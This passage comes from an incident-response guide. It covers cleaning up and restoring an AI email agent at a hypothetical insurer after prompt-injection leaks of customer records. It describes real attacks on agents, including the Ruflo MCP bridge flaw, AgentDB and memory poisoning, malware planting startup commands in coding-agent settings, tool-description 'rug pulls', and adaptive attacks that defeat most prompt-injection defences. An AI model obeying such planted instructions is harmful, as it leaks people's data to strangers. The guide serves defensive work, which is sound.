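> You can find this letter on our website. We do not expect to recover the missing records, but we will post an update there on 3 December, even if we have no news.
>
> [Name], data protection officer

The insurer's lawyers may want to remove the admission that 30 days was too short. They could reasonably soften "too short", but the notice should still mention the 30 days, because otherwise policyholders cannot understand why the insurer knows so much about one month and nothing about the two weeks before it.

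## Clearing out what an attacker left and restoring the agent

While the letters go out, the insurer's engineers will want to install a repaired policy connector and turn the agent back on. The repair stops new attacks through the same flaw, but it doesn't undo what an attacker has already done. If an attacker planted a note in the agent's memory in October, the note is still there after the update. A stolen key keeps working until somebody revokes it.

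### The Ruflo flaw

Ruflo is an open-source platform for coordinating groups of AI agents. Every tool call passes through one component, the MCP bridge, which offered 233 tools, including one for running system commands. In the default installation, the bridge accepted requests without a login from any network that could reach it. The flaw, CVE-2026-59726, scored 10 out of 10 for severity. Researchers at the security company Noma reported it on 30 June 2026, and the maintainers released a fix within 24 hours, according to SC Media's *Maximum severity vulnerability in Ruflo AI platform allows memory tampering* (2026).

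An attacker who reached the bridge could read the keys for the owner's AI accounts, copy conversations and start new agents at the owner's expense. They could also write to AgentDB, where Ruflo stores patterns it has learned, and so influence the answers all users received. According to Noma, cited in SecurityWeek's *Critical Ruflo Flaw Lets Attackers Spawn Rogue AI Swarms*, an attacker who can execute commands only has to chain more requests to achieve full compromise.

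The fix closed the bridge to other computers by default, required a login if an operator reopened it, and switched off the command tool. These changes control new requests but do not alter existing entries in AgentDB. The maintainers acknowledged this in their advisory: "A patched redeploy alone does NOT undo poisoning." Mote reports in *RufRoot Exposed the Hidden AI Agent Attack Surface* that they told users who might be affected to close the exposed ports, replace their AI keys, check the main database for tampering, and remove poisoned entries from AgentDB. SC Media also reports advice to rebuild the containers from a clean image.

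Nobody seems to have reported a real attack through this flaw. OffSeq (2026), a vulnerability tracker, has no record of one, although attack code appeared in a public collection in November. The case therefore shows that tampering can outlast a patch, but not how often this happens. Anyone who left the bridge open before updating should still check for tampering, because Noma found that an attacker could also erase the command history.

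### Where else planted instructions survive

In May 2026, malware called Mini Shai-Hulud spread through about 323 packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. It changed the settings of the coding agent Claude Code to run a command at the start of every session, and added a command to the editor VS Code that ran when someone opened a folder. Each time either command ran, the malware searched for credentials again and copied itself into other projects on the computer. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) concludes that clearing the conversation history or replacing the model is not enough after such an attack.

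The case also shows why the order of cleanup matters. If a developer had deleted the infected package and replaced every key but missed the startup command, the attacker would probably have stolen the new keys too. Responders should revoke old keys immediately but put new ones only into an environment they have already cleaned.

An attacker's instructions can also remain in the model's own configuration, where someone who checked only the agent's memory could miss them. The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) describes how a web page could plant lasting instructions in a model on the user's computer through an interface that required no login.

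Tool descriptions are easy to overlook because they often come from another company's server. The server can supply a harmless description when the customer approves the tool and change it later, which researchers call a "rug pull". Matsuoka recommends recording a hash of the approved description and requiring new approval if the description changes.

### Cleaning each kind of stored state

Before cleaning anything, the team should save a copy of the affected memory and files as evidence, where no agent can read it. It should also stop every agent that shares that memory or those files, because an agent that is still running could write the planted text back. The table gives a procedure for each kind of state.

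| Stored state | What an attacker could leave | How to clean it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | False facts, or instructions for later tasks | Restore a copy from before the attack and check it, or wipe the memory and rebuild it from trusted records |
| Retrieval index (the searchable store of documents the agent consults) | A document with hidden instructions | Delete the index and build a new one from documents whose origin the team knows |
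| Standing instructions and settings | A changed rule, or a startup command | Compare with the approved version and replace any file that differs |
| Skills and plugins (packages that teach an agent a task or add functions) | Hidden instructions or malicious code | Remove them all and reinstall only approved versions from the original source |
| Tool descriptions | Text that makes the agent misuse a tool | Compare with the approved text and block the tool if it differs |
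| Scheduled tasks | A task that runs after the agent restarts | List every task, find who created it and delete any that nobody can explain |
| Keys and tokens | A stolen copy | Revoke the old ones and issue new ones with fewer permissions |
| Execution environment | Altered programs or a hidden way back in | Build a new server or container from a clean image, without copying over old files |

Comparing files works well only if someone saved a clean copy before the attack. An organisation without one can ask the vendor for the original files, but it will have to reconstruct its own instructions from change records or write them again.

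A backup can also contain the problem, even if it was made before the flaw was introduced. The insurer installed the flawed connector on 26 September, but the agent was already reading strangers' emails by 25 September. A copy of its memory from that day could therefore contain a note that someone planted before the connector made it useful. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, from August 2026, describes research by the security company Forcepoint showing how hidden text on a web page can become a "fact" that an agent relies on weeks later in an unrelated task.

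### Wiping memory or removing entries

Wiping an agent's memory also deletes what it has legitimately learned. The insurer's agent may have noted that a customer prefers large print or is waiting for a call about a claim. A coding agent that has worked on the same project for a year could lose much more, such as the reasons for old design decisions that nobody wrote down elsewhere.

Selective removal would keep this material, but the team has to find every poisoned entry, and an attacker may need very few. In one experiment Matsuoka describes, three false memories successfully influenced an agent's choice of tools in up to 85.9% of attempts. In another, attackers without direct access to the memory planted records by sending the agent ordinary queries, much as a stranger can email the insurer.

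The poisoned text may also have changed form, because agents summarise long conversations and turn past tasks into procedures for future ones. Suppose a stranger's email claims that brokers may receive any client's details. The agent might summarise this as "brokers have access to client records" and later use the summary when writing a procedure. A search for the stranger's words would find the email but neither of the later entries. Mote warns that even after a long review, a team may struggle to prove it has found everything.

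Selective removal is much more reliable if each entry records who supplied the information and which earlier entries it came from. The team can then delete everything derived from a suspicious email. Matsuoka recommends keeping such records, letting entries from untrusted sources expire, and preventing outsiders' text from creating rules about what the agent may do. If the agent has no such records, wiping all the entries is safer.

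Mote would also prefer a clean rebuild when nobody can establish that the memory is intact, but argues that rebuilding a whole system after every doubt can't become normal practice. The choice is easy for the insurer because its policy system and mailbox already hold the important facts. It can wipe the memory and have staff note any outstanding promises to customers. Because the vendor hosts the memory, the insurer needs written confirmation that the deletion covered summaries and that no automatic backup will restore them.

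### Restoring an agent when prompt injection has no complete fix

The connector's supplier can repair the code that returned other customers' records, but nobody can promise that the agent will ignore the next stranger's instructions. Matsuoka cites a study by Nasr and colleagues of twelve defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to make a model break its rules). Many of these defences were originally reported to stop almost all attacks. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

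Newer models may resist more of these attacks, but an attacker can keep trying, because sending even 1,000 emails costs almost nothing. If each malicious email has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of 1,000 succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

An agent that reads outsiders' text should not return to service if it has unrestricted access to sensitive records and can send them to anyone. It may return if it can do little harm even when it obeys an attacker. Matsuoka argues for designing systems so that confidentiality does not depend on trusting the model. In such a system, software outside the model checks each proposed action and refuses any that breaks a fixed rule.

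This protection has drawbacks. One such system, CaMeL, keeps the user's instructions separate from untrusted data and restricts where the data can go. It completed 67% of the tasks in a standard test with its security guarantee in place. The guarantee also depends on every action passing through the checks, so a tool accidentally left outside them could undermine it.

The insurer should therefore assume in its restoration tests that the model will obey the attacker, and check what happens when it does. Whoever approves the restart should know that they are accepting some remaining risk.

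### Conditions for turning the agent back on

Suppose the supplier releases a repaired connector on Friday 13 November (the dates and figures in the insurer example are still invented). The insurer could require the following before it restores policy search.

| Condition | Test | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| The fix is running | Read the version from the running connector on every server | Every copy reports the repaired version |
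| The original attack fails | Try the published attack on test copies with the old and new connectors | It works on the old one and fails on the new one |
| Stored state is clean | Compare instructions, tool descriptions and scheduled tasks with the approved versions | No unexplained differences, and the vendor has confirmed the memory wipe |
| Permissions are narrower | Directly request another customer's record, then try to send a reply to an unknown address | The policy system refuses the first and the mail system refuses the second |
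| Monitoring works | Look up a decoy policyholder whom no real email concerns | The duty engineer receives an alert within five minutes |
| Named people approve | Show them the results and the remaining risks | The incident commander, the agent's owner and a board member sign the decision log |

The first test has to use the running software because an administrator can install an update and forget to restart the old process. If the vendor had repaired the flaw on its own servers, the insurer would need the date the fix reached its account.

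Repeating the attack can show that a repair fixed only part of the problem. In October 2026 IBM disclosed a flaw in Langflow that let anyone obtain an administrator's session without logging in. *MCP as the New Attack Surface* (Trent, 2026) reports that earlier fixes had made the session's token expire sooner but still let anyone get one without logging in. A tester who checked only the token's lifetime would have approved those fixes. GitLab (2026) records a similar failure in the agent software agentic-flow, where an earlier repair had missed the MCP server files. Testers should try every way of reaching the flaw, including any the researcher didn't use.

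Running the attack on the old connector checks that the test works, because if the attack fails on both versions, the tester may have copied it incorrectly. Even with a valid test, it takes about 300 failures in a row to be 95% confident that a particular email succeeds less than 1% of the time, and an attacker can write a different email. Directly requesting another customer's record is a much stronger test, because a fixed rule should refuse that request every time.

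Besides limiting policy search to the sender's own policy, the insurer can have the mail system send replies only to the address on file. If a stranger forges a policyholder's address, the reply then goes to the real policyholder.

### Reading before writing

The insurer should restore the agent's ability to read before its ability to send, because a person can delete a bad draft but can't recall an email a stranger has opened. Drafts should appear as plain text to prevent a leak like EchoLeak.

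| Stage | What the agent may do | What staff do |
|---|---|---|
| From 16 November | Draft answers to general questions, without access to policies | Check and send the drafts, and answer all other emails |
| From 23 November | Also read the sender's own policy | Check and send every draft |
| After two weeks without a serious alert | Send general answers itself | Check and send replies that contain policy details |

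The second stage starts after 19 November because the insurer writes to policyholders on that date to tell them it has cut off the system's access to their records. This would mislead them if access had already been restored. The website update on 3 December should mention that access has since been restored in a limited form.

Checking a draft might take two minutes, and writing a reply ten. At the same hourly cost, checking 400 drafts a day would cost €480, against €2,400 if staff wrote every reply, so the insurer can afford to keep human approval for quite a while. The main danger is that staff begin to approve drafts without reading them. To test for this, a supervisor could occasionally insert a draft containing a fake policyholder's details and see whether anyone stops it.

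The insurer should also decide in advance what would make it switch off the agent again:

- **Any reply that contains another customer's data:** stop the whole agent.
- **Any lookup of the decoy policyholder:** disable the policy connector.
- **More than five refused record requests in an hour:** disable policy search until someone has read the emails involved.
- **No logs for 15 minutes:** disable policy search until they return.
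- **News that the repair was incomplete:** disable the policy connector and repeat the tests.

A stranger could deliberately trigger the third measure by sending a few malicious emails, so that measure should disable only policy search. The attacker could then cause some inconvenience but couldn't shut down the whole service. The limit of five is a guess, and the team should adjust it after seeing how many refusals ordinary emails cause.

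### The review afterwards

The insurer's incident commander might hold the review in early December, while people still remember what they did. The decision log shows when most of those actions happened.

| Interval | Time taken | Change to the playbook |
|---|---|---|
| First known disclosure to its detection | At least 21 days | Send an alert when the policy and the sender don't match |
| Advisory to disabling the connector | 1 hour | None; keep practising |
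| Advisory to the first confirmed improper lookup | 8 hours | Prepare the database query beforehand |
| Confirming the nine cases to contacting those customers | 1 day | Keep an approved letter ready |
| Advisory to the letter about the unlogged period | 9 days | Keep tool-call logs for six months |

The first row shows the more serious weakness, since strangers had been obtaining customers' details for three weeks without anyone noticing. Counting only from the advisory's arrival would leave out those weeks and make the insurer's response look fast. The 21 days is a minimum, because an earlier leak could have happened during the period without logs.

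Each change needs an owner and a deadline, and the team should test it. For example, someone can send the test agent a request for another customer's policy and see whether the new alert fires. The reviewers should also look at what went well only by luck. If the duty engineer disabled the connector within an hour only because a particular colleague was in the office, the playbook still needs work.

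### Retiring a capability

The insurer should retire a capability rather than restore it if an attacker could use it to do serious harm, no rule outside the model can prevent that harm, and human checks would cost more than the capability saves.

The agent's ability to search all policies by surname is a good candidate for removal. It was useful mainly for brokers, who write on behalf of many clients. A fixed rule can't easily distinguish a broker's proper request from a stranger's, and a person checking each search has to do most of the work anyway. If brokers send 20 emails a day, having staff answer them at €6 each costs €120 a day, which is a reasonable price for removing a search that made it possible to steal any policyholder's details.

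The insurer should retire the search by removing it from the connector and revoking its permission in the policy system. If the insurer only hides the tool in the agent's settings, a later update or a hurried administrator could turn it back on. It should remove address changes the same way, because the connector still offers them even though the insurer disabled them long ago. The inventory should record why the insurer removed each capability, so that a new manager who finds the agent inconvenient learns about the nine customers before asking to restore a capability.
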